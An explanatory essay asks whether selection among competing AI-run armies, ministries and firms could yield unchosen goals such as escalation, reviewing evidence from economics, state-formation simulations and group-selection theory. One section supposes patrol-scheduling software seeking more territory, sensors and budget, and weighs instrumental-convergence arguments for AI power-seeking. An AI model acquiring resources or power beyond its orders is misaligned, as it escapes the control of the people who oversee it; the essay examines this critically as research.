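# Can Competition Among AI-Run Institutions Produce Goals Nobody Chose?

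## What would it mean for an institution to have a goal nobody chose?

People set up armies, ministries and firms for their own purposes, and much of what these institutions do follows from those purposes. Competition can also change how institutions behave without anyone deciding on the change. Some institutions die out, while others grow or attract imitators, so whatever practices the successful ones happen to use become more common. Biologists call this selection, and economists and anthropologists have borrowed the idea to explain markets and customs. Recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether it also applies to AI systems and to AI-enabled institutions, meaning state bodies, armed forces and firms in which AI systems make or carry out a large share of the decisions. They worry that competition could produce many institutions that escalate conflicts or gather power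 although nobody wanted them to.

The process is easiest to see among firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, supposed that wages rise and that every businessman denies having adjusted his workforce in response. The denials can all be true, and the typical firm can still end up using less labour. Suppose that 50 firms employ ten workers per machine and another 50 employ six, for an average of eight. Higher wages then bankrupt 30 of the firms that employ ten. The remaining 70 average about seven, and an economist who saw only the averages would think that firms had cut back on labour, though none had. The survivors may not know that their ratio of workers to machines saved them, and may credit hard work instead.

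Alchian wanted to free economics from the assumption that firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results, so the aim of maximising profit does not determine which action to choose. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, and those may all be mediocre. Alchian accepted that businessmen plan, and he held that foresight is enough to produce well-adapted firms but that they can also arise without it.

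Later economists found that the conduct that survives can differ from the conduct that owners would want. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which owners decide how much of a firm's earnings to take out as dividends and how much to leave in. A firm that aims at the highest expected payout keeps only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses can wipe out, so different rules give the best long-run odds of survival. Such a market could come to consist largely of firms that hoard cash, even though no owner wanted a hoard. This could happen only if some firms hoarded to begin with, since selection works on practices that somebody has already tried.

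### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) wrote that a population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, when the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and when offspring resemble their parents in that success, which is heredity. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the requirements and proposed two reformulations. Lewontin's version carries over to institutions because he left the mechanism of inheritance open. Traits could be inherited through culture as well as genes, and whole populations could take the place of individual organisms.

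Firms fit the conditions most easily. Firms in the same trade differ in their prices, hiring and inventory. Some expand and others close, and a new branch takes over the manuals, software and habits of its parent. Armies differ in how they promote officers and in how much a junior commander may do without orders. An army succeeds when it wins, when the state that pays for it lasts, or when foreign officers come to study its methods. It passes on its practices through drill books, academies, and officers who were promoted under the old system and now pick their own successors.

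The three conditions are harder to apply to a ministry. A country has only one treasury, so the variation lies between countries or between decades. A treasury does not go bankrupt, so success has to mean a larger budget, a wider remit, or foreign governments adopting its procedures. Heredity is strong, since statutes and files outlast any minister, but selection is probably weak because there are so few ministries and it takes so long to see which does better. Lewontin himself warned in 1970 that theories of selection above the level of the individual were plentiful and direct evidence almost wholly absent. An institution that meets the three conditions can undergo selection, but historical evidence is needed to tell how much it has undergone.

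### Elimination and imitation

Selection among institutions can work by elimination, when losers disappear, or by imitation, when losers copy winners and survive. Both happened with web browsers. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recounts how users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer until the company released the last version in 2022. Microsoft carried on with a replacement, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

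Imitation usually works faster than elimination, because a beaten army can rebuild on the victor's model long before its state would have fallen. It is also less discriminating. Alchian argued that where nobody can work out the best course, firms copy whatever the successful ones seem to have in common, and he traced conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising policies to this habit. Firms sometimes copy wrongly, and a few of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Practices that help nobody can spread too. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) cites a simulation by Strang and Macy (2001) in which organisations that imitate success are especially prone to worthless management fads. The managers choose to copy, but they may not know which of the things they copied made the difference, or what the practice will do to their own organisation in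 the long run.

### What counts as a goal

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Their definition makes it possible to describe an institution's goals without attributing a mind to it, which sociologists have good reason to be wary of doing. Something is goal-directed if it corrects itself after a disturbance (persistence) and reaches the same end by different means and from different starting points (plasticity). A homing torpedo meets both conditions. In this sense, an institution has an unchosen goal when it reliably pushes towards an outcome that no designer, leader or member selected as an aim.

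Suppose an army promotes officers by the number of engagements they win, because wins are easy to count. The government closes one stretch of border to patrols, and clashes rise on another. It then forbids patrols altogether, and clashes begin at checkpoints. The army is pushing towards contact with the enemy by whatever route remains open, although each officer wants a promotion and the general staff would prefer a quiet border. The firms with few workers per machine, by contrast, do not have a goal of saving labour, because nothing inside them would restore the ratio if it slipped. Selection can give an institution a goal only by spreading a rule or routine that corrects errors, such as the army's promotion rule.

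An institution's members may be fully aware of a goal that none of them chose. The philosopher Jon Elster held in 1983 that an institution's effects can explain its existence only if the people who produce those effects do not intend them, the beneficiaries do not recognise them, and a feedback loop from the effects keeps the institution going. The sociologists Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa still require someone to have demonstrated the loop, but they do not require people to be unaware of the effects, since it is very rare for a lasting practice to have effects that everyone involved has missed. Every officer in the example may see what the promotion rule does, and deplore it. They also reject talk of what "society" or "capitalism" wants. On their account, individual capitalists have wants, but competition can bankrupt those who do not pursue profit, whatever they would rather do.

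The Young Men's Christian Association is a real but less clear-cut case. It began as a body for winning converts. As conditions changed, it opened its membership to all ages and religions, and its purpose shifted towards building character through exercise and social activities. Zald and Denton described the change in 1963, and Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat it as an example of drift under new selection pressures. But at some point its leaders presumably noticed the new purpose and approved of it, and from then on they had also chosen it.

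### Four causes of the same behaviour

An army may keep getting into fights because somebody deliberately chose that it should. A minister, for example, may secretly want a war. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) used the term "hidden-hand" for explanations in which events that look accidental turn out to be designed.

Incentives are another possibility. Officers who understand the promotion rule look for engagements because engagements help them get promoted, and the army can become more violent without any of them wanting it to. Nozick also distinguished this from selection. He described equilibrium processes, in which each part adjusts to its surroundings and the adjustments add up to a pattern, and filtering processes, in which something removes whatever does not fit the pattern. Either can produce an outcome that nobody intended, so the absence of a plan is not evidence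 of selection. The two can also combine, since the adjustments of some institutions may form the filter that others face.

The AI system's own planning is a cause that older institutions did not have. Software that schedules patrols might work out that more territory, more sensors and a larger budget would help it carry out almost any order, and so try to get them. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that capable agents in general will tend to seek power because it helps with a wide range of aims. Researchers dispute how much this claim predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines leading defences of it, including theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and concludes that none establishes it in a form strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential threat. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth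 in the claim but doubts its usefulness for prediction, because one cannot always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's ultimate goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A system inside one ministry or firm seldom has that chance, so blaming its planning for the institution's power-seeking requires evidence about that particular system.

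Selection explains the same army differently. Among forces with different promotion rules, those that happened to count engagements won more often or drew more imitators, so the rule spread. The officers who first adopted it may have had other reasons. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa treat intentions as a source of variation that explains why a practice appeared somewhere, and they use selection to explain why it is now common.

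### Telling selection from the rest

The most direct check is to follow individual institutions over time. In the wage example, every surviving firm keeps its old ratio, and the average moves because the set of firms has changed. If owners had knowingly responded to wages, the same firms would have new ratios. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates these two kinds of change exactly. Imitation makes the check harder to interpret, because a firm that copies another does change. But practices copied from successful institutions should spread outwards from them and carry along useless features of the original, whereas people responding to an incentive should arrive at the practice independently, wherever the incentive applies.

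The other causes leave different evidence. A policy that a leader chose should be open to change when the leader changes. Selection needs several rounds of survival or copying to have any effect, whereas an AI system's planning could be visible in its first deployment, even in an institution without rivals or predecessors.

An experiment can rule out other causes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put groups of twenty AI agents into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their written instructions, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. No agent learned the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so the agents could not have planned or knowingly responded to incentives. In a comparison condition, the experimenters removed agents at random, so that any trend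 there would come from the copying itself. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined wrong answers, and from 38% to 67% under random removal. The rise under random removal could be chance, since there were only ten runs. Without this comparison, though, the whole rise in the market would have looked like an effect of selection.

Luck can also produce results that look like selection, as Alchian showed with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A firm may likewise have lasted a century by luck alone, and nobody can judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started out.

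### How long selection takes

The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage and on the length of a cycle, meaning one round of survival, growth or copying. Take a variant that 1% of institutions hold, and let it grow 10% faster per cycle than its rival. Its odds, the ratio of institutions that have it to institutions that lack it, start at 1 to 99 and rise by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. The variant reaches half the population when

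1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 cycles.

The variant's share stays small for a long time. It is still under 3% after ten cycles and about 10% after twenty-five. The 48 cycles take about 1,200 years if each lasts 25 years, roughly a human generation, but less than a year if each lasts a week. Hendrycks likewise observes that what matters for AI is the number of generations rather than calendar time. With a smaller advantage of 1% per cycle, the variant needs about 460 cycles, which take nearly nine years if each lasts a week.

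The calculation applies even if the institutions don't fight or want the same thing. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria if one divides faster, even in a broth with more food than either can use. But the calculation does require a steady advantage, and the advantage may not hold. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that as capital moves between firms and prices change, the firms' relative profitability can shift so much that inefficient firms drive out efficient ones.

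It also requires faithful copying. Suppose one in ten institutions with the variant loses it each cycle, through a reform or a botched handover. Their number relative to the rival's then changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per cycle, so the variant shrinks from its original 1% however long the competition goes on.

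## Did war spread institutions that nobody planned?

*A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) dates the first state to about 4000 BCE. By 1500 CE, large states covered much of Europe, Asia and North Africa, and their governments taxed and conscripted millions of people. The villagers who first came under a state cannot have been aiming for one, since nobody had seen one. Scholars have long suspected that war drove much of this change. It could have done so by selection, if societies with certain institutions kept beating societies without them.

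### Losers who could not flee

Carneiro rejected theories in which villages had agreed to unite, because he could not find any community in history that had given up its independence without outside force. Karl Wittfogel, for example, had argued that farmers merged their villages to run large irrigation works, but archaeologists had found that full states existed in Mesopotamia, China and Mexico well before large-scale irrigation. There was evidence of war in the early stages of states almost everywhere. But people had also fought in many places where no state arose, so Carneiro concluded that war was necessary but not sufficient, and looked for what else was required.

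Carneiro argued that the effect of war depended on whether the losers could get away. In the Amazon basin, villages lay at least 10 or 15 miles apart even where they clustered, and almost any patch of forest would grow crops. Villages there fought for revenge, women and prestige. A beaten village could move to a distant part of the forest and live about as well as before, so war scattered people and kept them independent. The coast of Peru has some 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Once farmers had filled the good land there, villages fought over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. Those allowed to stay had to grow more food to pay tribute, and sometimes the victors absorbed their village outright. Over time villages became chiefdoms, chiefdoms became kingdoms that each filled a valley, and the Incas finally conquered them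 all. Carneiro called this confinement circumscription. He admitted that he had inferred the sequence for Peru, though he thought it consistent with the archaeology.

Some chiefdoms had arisen where the theory did not predict them. Early European voyagers described paramount chiefs along the Amazon, with open forest for hundreds of miles behind the banks. Carneiro replied that the river's yearly floods left such fertile soil, and the river held so much food, that people defeated in war would rather submit than leave. Neighbours can also hem a village in. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon had observed that among the Yanomamö of Venezuela, villages at the centre of the territory were closer together, fought more, grew larger and had stronger headmen than villages at the edge.

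On this account, the state was an unplanned result of people pursuing other goals. The victors wanted land or tribute, and they rewarded their best warriors with posts in the conquered territory. These men raised labour for roads, fortresses and temples, and became an upper class. Some later steps were more deliberate. Carneiro noted that the Incas had an explicit policy of trying persuasion before force, and that the threat of attack could be enough to make a small state submit.

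Circumscription explains why political units became fewer and larger, but consolidation alone is not selection among institutions. Suppose all the villages in a valley were identical, luck decided every battle, and the winners absorbed the losers. The valley would still end up under one ruler, but no custom would have spread at the expense of another. Selection requires that the villages differ in some way that affects who wins, and that the winners pass that difference on.

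A later statistical study, *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, questions whether conquest was present when chiefdoms and states first formed. It criticises Carneiro for assuming that every community wanted to conquer its neighbours. Across cultures, wars of conquest are associated with political complexity, and they were virtually absent among independent communities. Chiefdoms and states may therefore have taken up conquest after they had formed. Carneiro's later work allowed for simple chiefdoms that form without conquest.

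### A simulation of war and institutions

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) considers how societies differ in their "ultrasocial" norms and institutions, which let huge numbers of unrelated people cooperate. Examples include professional bureaucracies, education systems such as China's Mandarin system, religions open to all peoples, and a readiness to trust people from other ethnic groups. These norms and institutions burden the smaller units that make up a society, while the benefits appear only at the scale of the whole. An ethnic group that trusts outsiders is vulnerable to groups that cooperate only among themselves. When a large state breaks up, its provinces may gradually lose such institutions, as happened in parts of western Europe after the fall of Rome.

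The simulation covers Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, on a grid of squares 100 km on a side. Each square has an elevation and a type of land, such as farmland, desert or steppe. At the start, every farming square is an independent polity, or self-governing unit. Each farming square also has a list of ultrasocial traits and a list of military technologies, with each item marked present or absent.

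Left to themselves, squares rarely have ultrasocial traits. At each step a square may gain a missing trait with a small probability *g* or lose one it has with a much larger probability *l*. Without war, the share of traits present settles at

*g* / (*g* + *l*).

For example, if the chance of gaining a trait were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of losing it were 1 in 500, about 5% of the possible traits would be present at any time, which is the same problem of unfaithful copying described earlier.

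War works in the other direction. Squares on a border attack in random directions, and the stronger side is the one with more land and more ultrasocial traits. A polity's power is

*P* = 1 + *β* × *U* × *S*,

where *S* is its number of squares, *U* is the average number of traits per square, and *β* sets how much the traits count. A defender in the mountains gets a bonus. The attack succeeds with probability

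(*P* of attacker − *P* of defender) / (*P* of attacker + *P* of defender),

and it always fails if this is zero or less. Let *β* be 1, and let a polity of ten squares with three traits each attack one of ten squares with one trait each, on flat land. Their powers are 31 and 11, so the attack succeeds with probability 20/42, or about 48%. But a polity of thirty squares with one trait each also has a power of 31, and the same attack on it would always fail. Size can make up for weak institutions.

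After a successful attack, the winner annexes the square and may also replace its culture, which the researchers call ethnocide. The square's list of ultrasocial traits then becomes a copy of the attacker's, so the square loses any traits the attacker lacks. Historically, ethnocide could mean forced conversion, a new language, the replacement of the educated elite, or the killing or expulsion of the inhabitants. Military technology makes ethnocide more likely. If the probability on flat land were 10% for an attacker with no military technologies and 90% for one with all of them, it would be 50% for an attacker with half of them. Mountains lower the probability.

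The technologies stand for the chariots, mounted archery, stirrups and heavy cavalry that horse-riding nomads developed or helped to spread. At the start, only the squares next to the Eurasian steppe have them. They then pass from neighbour to neighbour at a set rate and never disappear. Polities also break up at random, with a higher chance if they are large and a lower chance if they have many ultrasocial traits.

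The simulation meets Lewontin's conditions for selection. Polities vary in how many ultrasocial traits they have, those with more tend to win, and conquered squares come to resemble their conquerors. Turchin and colleagues presented this process as a form of cultural group selection, a theory that has critics. Near the steppe, where ethnocide is most likely, war spreads ultrasocial traits faster than squares lose them, so large states form.

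### How well the simulation fits

To test the simulation, the researchers used historical atlases to draw a map for each century and counted how often each square had belonged to a polity of more than about 100,000 square kilometres. With 2,647 farming squares and three periods of a thousand years, they had 7,941 values to predict. The simulation, averaged over 20 runs, explained 65% of the variation. Its large states appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and North China and later in the Mediterranean, India and South China, much as they did in history.

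The researchers then switched off parts of the simulation. Without the effects of mountains, it explained 48% of the variation. It explained 16% when military technology no longer made ethnocide more likely, so that war was equally intense everywhere, and 17% when the technologies started in random places instead of beside the steppe.

None of these tests removed war. They show that the fit depends on war being more decisive near the steppe. A version without any war would have shown little, because polities in this simulation grow only by conquest and each would have remained a single square. The simulation therefore can't show whether large states could have arisen through trade, marriage or agreement. *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution* (Salali, Whitehouse and Hochberg, 2015) describes a more abstract simulation in which peaceful neighbours can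 merge once their land is nearly full. The merged groups can then expand by growth or by war, and in one long run a single group came to hold 69% of the territory. Because the landscape is invented, this simulation shows only that mergers can start the process, not whether they did.

Distance from the steppe may also be a proxy for something other than war. In a separate statistical analysis, Turchin and colleagues found that it was the best single predictor of where large states formed, ahead of elevation and how long people had farmed there. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, again singled out distance from the steppe and length of time farming. But goods, crops and ideas also travelled along the steppe and the trade routes near it. Anything that helped states grow, and that spread outwards from the steppe at about the right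 speed, could have produced a similar map.

The steppe cannot explain the first states. Arguing against an older theory about nomads conquering farmers, Carneiro had already pointed out that nomadic herding began in the Old World only after the earliest states had formed, and that states in the Americas arose without it. Turchin and colleagues accordingly limited their hypothesis to very large states in Africa, Europe and Asia, and left the Americas to later work.

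### How far the parameters were fitted

The reported 65% is partly a measure of how closely the simulation can be made to fit a map its designers already had. The simulation has twelve parameters, though only four make much difference. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019) rebuilt it in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* and noted that the original team had chosen the parameter values partly by searching for those that best fitted the historical record. Turchin and colleagues did find that a broad range of values still explained about half the variation or more, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setting. A harder test would be to fit the parameters to one part of the world and use them to predict another.

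Madge and colleagues reproduced the original results closely and then compared the simulation with other records. Large states appear in places that match the historical distribution of city populations fairly well, but the sizes and shapes of individual states differ from those of real ones. Every polity has at least a 5% chance of breaking up at each two-year step, so most are tiny, and even the territory of the Roman Empire is usually divided among many of them.

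They also tested the role of war more directly by checking whether simulated attacks happen where real battles did. The match was poor for the map as a whole, but in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa the simulation explained about 10% to 40% of the variation in battles. Some of the mismatch may come from the list of battles, which Madge and colleagues had taken from Wikipedia. The list includes few battles in sub-Saharan Africa, where the simulation has a great many attacks.

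In another version of the model, polities preferred to attack weak neighbours instead of choosing at random. The fit for the three periods fell from 66%, 66% and 49% to 22%, 39% and 26%. Large states now spread everywhere, and it hardly mattered where the military technologies started. The original parameter values suited random attacks, so other values might do better. But rulers surely looked for weak targets some of the time, and a theory about the effects of war should still hold when they do.

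### The same map without better institutions

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, criticised the 2013 simulation for starting the pressure from the steppe everywhere at once, in 1500 BCE, and for generating thousands of tiny, short-lived states. The simulation also failed to reproduce the sudden growth of the largest states after 600 BCE, when the Persian empire formed, followed by the Roman and Han empires. Bennett built a different simulation that explained 73% of the variation on essentially the same historical map, with nomadic confederations included.

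His states have no ultrasocial traits. Each consists of farmers and a smaller class of warriors, and it annexes a region when it can bring 20% more warriors there than the current holder. Supplies limit its reach. When a state can no longer expand, its warriors keep multiplying until there are nearly as many as the land can support, and the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war. About 30% of states end this way, including all the largest, and their neighbours conquer the rest.

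The very large states come from an arms race. Nomads north of the Black and Caspian Seas begin to fight on horseback in 1000 BCE, and the practice spreads across the steppe in about 500 years. Nomadic tribes extort goods from farming states within 200 km. Once the states within a single tribe's reach have a combined population of more than six million, tribes form confederations that can strike up to 550 km away. Any state that faces a more efficient army improves its own, which forces its other neighbours to improve theirs.

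Bennett had to set several regional developments by hand: where and when the first states appeared, when various regions became productive farmland, a doubling of farm yields around 1000 CE, and the arrival of efficient transport by sea in the Mediterranean and by camel in the Near East. Changing these inputs changes the simulated history. If camels come into use in 600 BCE instead of 900 BCE, states spread into Europe and India more slowly. Without the nomads, no very large states form. He also tried letting armies improve steadily with world population, but then all states improved equally and none came to dominate.

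Bennett fitted his parameters too. He chose the figure of six million people because it made the first confederation and the Persian empire appear on time. But he could not make every date fit. In the version with late camels, he had to lower the figure to four million to keep the western confederation on schedule, and the nomads near China then joined forces 300 years too early. The standard version also clearly fails after 500 CE, when it fills Europe and South Asia with a few giant states where the historical record has many smaller ones.

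His result weakens the case that war selected better institutions. The states in his simulation are equally competent except in military efficiency, yet its map is slightly more accurate than the 2013 version's. Bennett concluded that trade, forms of government and ideology apparently played secondary roles, although he expected more detailed data to show a larger role for them. His earlier simulation, in *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States* (2016), explained about 60% of the variation without nomads, mainly through civil wars. Knowing where large states stood is not enough to determine which of these mechanisms produced that pattern.

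Selection can still act on the armies in Bennett's simulation, since efficient ones conquer more land and the factions of a broken state inherit its efficiency. But the improvements come from states responding to a stronger rival. Historical rulers often chose such responses knowingly, even if they would have preferred not to need them. For example, most large farming states near the steppe eventually adopted some version of the Chinese *heqin* policy, which gave the nomads luxury goods and trade concessions so that they would not raid.

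### The Seshat databank

Other researchers have looked for the effects of war in data on many societies. The largest source is Seshat, a databank in which researchers and research assistants, with advice from experts, code historical and archaeological information about past polities. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used it to study 373 polities in 35 areas over almost 10,000 years. They recorded the presence or absence of 46 military technologies, from metals and projectiles to armour and fortifications, and asked what predicted changes in them.

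World population played a major role in which military technologies a state had, perhaps because more people means more potential inventors. Closeness to the Silk Routes and the arrival of iron and cavalry also mattered. A state's own population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role. A state's military technology seems to have depended more on which technologies were spreading at the time than on how well the state was run.

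This pattern is consistent with imitation. The researchers argued that once a weapon gave one society an edge, its neighbours came under pressure to adopt it. But they counted a technology as present whether a society had invented it or copied it, so their data cannot show whether cavalry spread because kings saw it win and adopted it or because kings without it lost their thrones.

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested 17 possible causes of larger and more complex societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. The combination of agriculture and military technology best explained the growth in size and complexity. Irrigation, trade, storable grain and belief in moralising gods explained less, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study.

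The researchers used a model of change over time, which gives better evidence of cause than a comparison of societies at one date. If cavalry regularly arrives before a state grows, the growth did not bring the cavalry. But contact with a richer neighbour could bring cavalry first and literate officials a century later, even if neither caused the other. A ruler who intends to expand may also buy horses in advance. And with so many combinations to choose from, the best one may have come out ahead partly by chance. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this kind of mathematical history, report that critics from archaeology, economics and the study of early states have objected more generally this year that patterns across many societies may not support the causal conclusions Turchin draws from them.

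The results are also less independent than their number suggests. Of the 127 works in the review, about 30% engage with the Seshat databank and 35% have Turchin as an author. Mistakes in the databank, or habits in how its staff code doubtful cases, could affect many studies at once.

### The retraction

One such mistake led *Nature* to retract a paper in 2021. Several of Seshat's founders had published the paper in 2019, reporting that societies became complex before they came to believe in gods who punish wrongdoing. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount, the anthropologist Bret Beheim and colleagues found that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the 2019 team had recoded them as evidence that the belief was absent. Small, early societies tend to leave no writing, so the recoding would make the belief appear later than it did. When Beheim and colleagues used only the observed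 data, or filled the gaps with a standard statistical method, the result reversed.

The databank's researchers returned to the question with a new analysis in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that social complexity and moralising religion go together because they share two causes, warfare between groups and the resources to support it, and that neither directly produces the other. This analysis no longer emphasises which came first, but it makes another causal claim from the same databank and gives war an even larger role.

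The retraction does not affect the 2013 simulation, which Turchin and colleagues had tested against atlases. Bennett checked the simulation's dataset and found a few squares with the wrong type of land or coastline, but judged that they made no difference to the published results. Weapons are also easier to code than beliefs, because iron and fortifications survive in the ground. Missing evidence is a greater problem for professional officials, schools and trust between strangers. If archaeologists find no trace of officials in an early society, it may have had none, or its records may have rotted.

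### Where the institutions came from

The simulations offer an explanation of how institutions that help to win wars might spread, but not of how people came up with them. In the 2013 simulation, a bureaucracy appears in a square by chance, with a fixed low probability *g*, as a mutation does in a gene. The map would look the same whether *g* stood for a reformer's careful design, a priest's religious vision or a clerk's convenience, and it could stand for any of them.

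In *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021) describe how people may change rules consciously or unconsciously, and how the new rules spread when the group that has them absorbs other groups, when outsiders copy it, or when people move to it. They also give an example of conquest spreading planned institutions. Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up centralised administrations in Latin America to extract wealth for Europe. These administrations helped the colonists and held back the region's economies long afterwards.

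Even the spread of an institution can be deliberate, as when a conqueror replaces a province's educated elite with his own people. In the 2013 simulation, this counts as one form of ethnocide. But the conqueror could hardly have planned the pattern over three thousand years, in which provinces from Egypt to China came under large states with similar kinds of institutions. To find out how much of that pattern came from selection, historians would have to follow particular institutions through particular wars. They would need to see whether states that lacked those institutions fell or copied them after a defeat, and whether other states had already adopted them for other reasons.

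The simulations also make all states equally warlike. In the 2013 version, every border square gets the same chance to attack, and a polity that wins is no more likely to attack again than one that loses. Bennett's states all follow the same rule for when to annex a region. War in these simulations can therefore favour states that are large, cohesive or good at supplying distant armies, but it cannot favour more belligerent ones.

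## Is group selection a sound explanation of how such institutions spread?

The 2013 simulation relies on conquest to spread cooperative institutions faster than regions lose them. It therefore assumes group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups with it do better than groups without it. Darwin explained human morality in the same way. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) quotes his view that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Biologists largely abandoned group selection in the 1960s because of an objection that anthropologists had to answer when they revived the idea to explain customs and institutions.

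### Cheats inside the group

The biologists George Williams and John Maynard Smith did most to establish that objection about what happens inside each group. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) gives the example of a warrior who stays at the rear while everyone else fights. He shares in the victory and is less likely to die. A gene that inclines men to hang back will therefore become more common in every village with each generation. Brave villages may win more wars, but they would have to replace cowardly villages faster than cowards replace brave men within each village. Pinker considers this possible in theory but unlikely in practice, because groups would have to bud off new groups faster than their members have children.

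Migration adds to the difficulty. Selection among villages depends on their differences, and people who move take their genes with them, which makes the villages more alike. Richerson and colleagues accept that, outside groups of close relatives, genetic differences between groups are hard to maintain unless very few people move.

They also point out that the difficulty arises only for cooperative traits that put the individuals who have them at a disadvantage. A better way of storing grain can spread through a village because each family gains from it, and it can also help the village outlast its neighbours. Much of what makes an army effective, such as good maps, similarly benefits individuals as well as the group. The difficulty does arise for military service and honest tax collection, because a man who dodges the draft or takes a bribe gains at other people's expense.

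### The Price equation

Cheating within groups and competition between them can go on at the same time, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. The geneticist George Price worked out how to add them up in the early 1970s. For groups of equal size, his equation is

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W* Δ*Z*).

*z̄* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over one generation, and *w̄* is average fitness, the mean number of offspring or copies each member leaves. *W* and *Z* are the average fitness and the share of cooperators in a single group. The covariance, Cov(*W*, *Z*), is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster, so it measures selection between groups. The last term is the change in the share of cooperators inside each group, multiplied by that group's fitness and averaged over all groups. If copying is faithful, this term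 measures selection within groups.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 members, with 80% cooperators in the first and 20% in the second. Everybody gains from living among cooperators, but each cooperator pays for it. A member's fitness is 1, plus 0.5 times the group's share of cooperators, minus 0.1 for those who cooperate. In the first group, cooperators have a fitness of 1.3 and defectors 1.4. In the second, cooperators have 1.0 and defectors 1.1. The numbers then change over one generation as follows:

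| | Cooperators | Defectors | Total | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 → 104 | 20 → 28 | 100 → 132 | 80% → 78.8% |
| Second group | 20 → 20 | 80 → 88 | 100 → 108 | 20% → 18.5% |
| Both together | 100 → 124 | 100 → 116 | 200 → 240 | 50% → 51.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the first group grows by 32% and the second by only 8%. In the equation, the covariance is 0.036 and the within-group term is −0.016. Dividing each by the average fitness of 1.2 gives a gain of 3.0 percentage points from competition between the groups and a loss of 1.3 points from cheating within them.

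The result depends on how much the groups differ. If they start with 55% and 45% cooperators, competition between them raises the overall share of cooperators by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cheating lowers it by about two points, so the share falls from 50% to about 48%.

Even the favourable case does not last if the same two groups continue. The share of cooperators in the first group keeps falling, and after 18 generations they are a minority there too. Cooperation can persist only if something keeps restoring the difference between groups, for example if cooperators leave to found their own groups.

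The equation holds for any population as a matter of arithmetic. It can show how much of a change came from differences between groups, but only if somebody has measured the groups.

### Kin selection and group selection

The example follows a simple rule. Let *F* be the fraction of all the variation in cooperation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same share of cooperators and 1 if each group consists entirely of one type. Cooperation then spreads whenever

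*F* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit of living among cooperators (0.5) and *c* is the cost of being one (0.1). *F* therefore has to exceed 0.2. It is 0.36 when the groups have 80% and 20% cooperators, but only 0.01 when they have 55% and 45%.

This is Hamilton's rule with *F* in place of relatedness. The biologist William Hamilton proposed the rule in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. Relatedness here measures how much more likely cooperators' help is to go to other cooperators than it would be by chance. Family ties are the usual cause, but any process that brings cooperators together has the same effect.

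Stuart West, Andy Gardner and colleagues regard group selection as kin selection under another description. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the dispute and finds opinions ranging from complete equivalence to equivalence only in special cases. The two methods are clearly equivalent when each contribution is worth the same whatever others do. The dispute is over cases where a contribution's value depends on what others do, as when one soldier standing firm is useless unless the others stand firm too. Gardner and others can still calculate a cost and a benefit statistically in these cases, but their critics object that the figures no longer have a natural meaning.

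The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2012) argued for keeping both methods in *Too late*, a reply to Pinker's essay. He compared them to coordinate systems. An engineer could plot a satellite's orbit from the centre of the Earth or from a passing meteor and get the same orbit, but would learn much more from the first. Henrich argued that it helps to track groups when groups die out in wars.

If the methods are equivalent, the critics have shown that "group selection" can be a way of counting, but not that war failed to spread institutions. The explanation then has to come from whatever brought cooperators together, which is family in a beehive but must be something else in a state of a million people.

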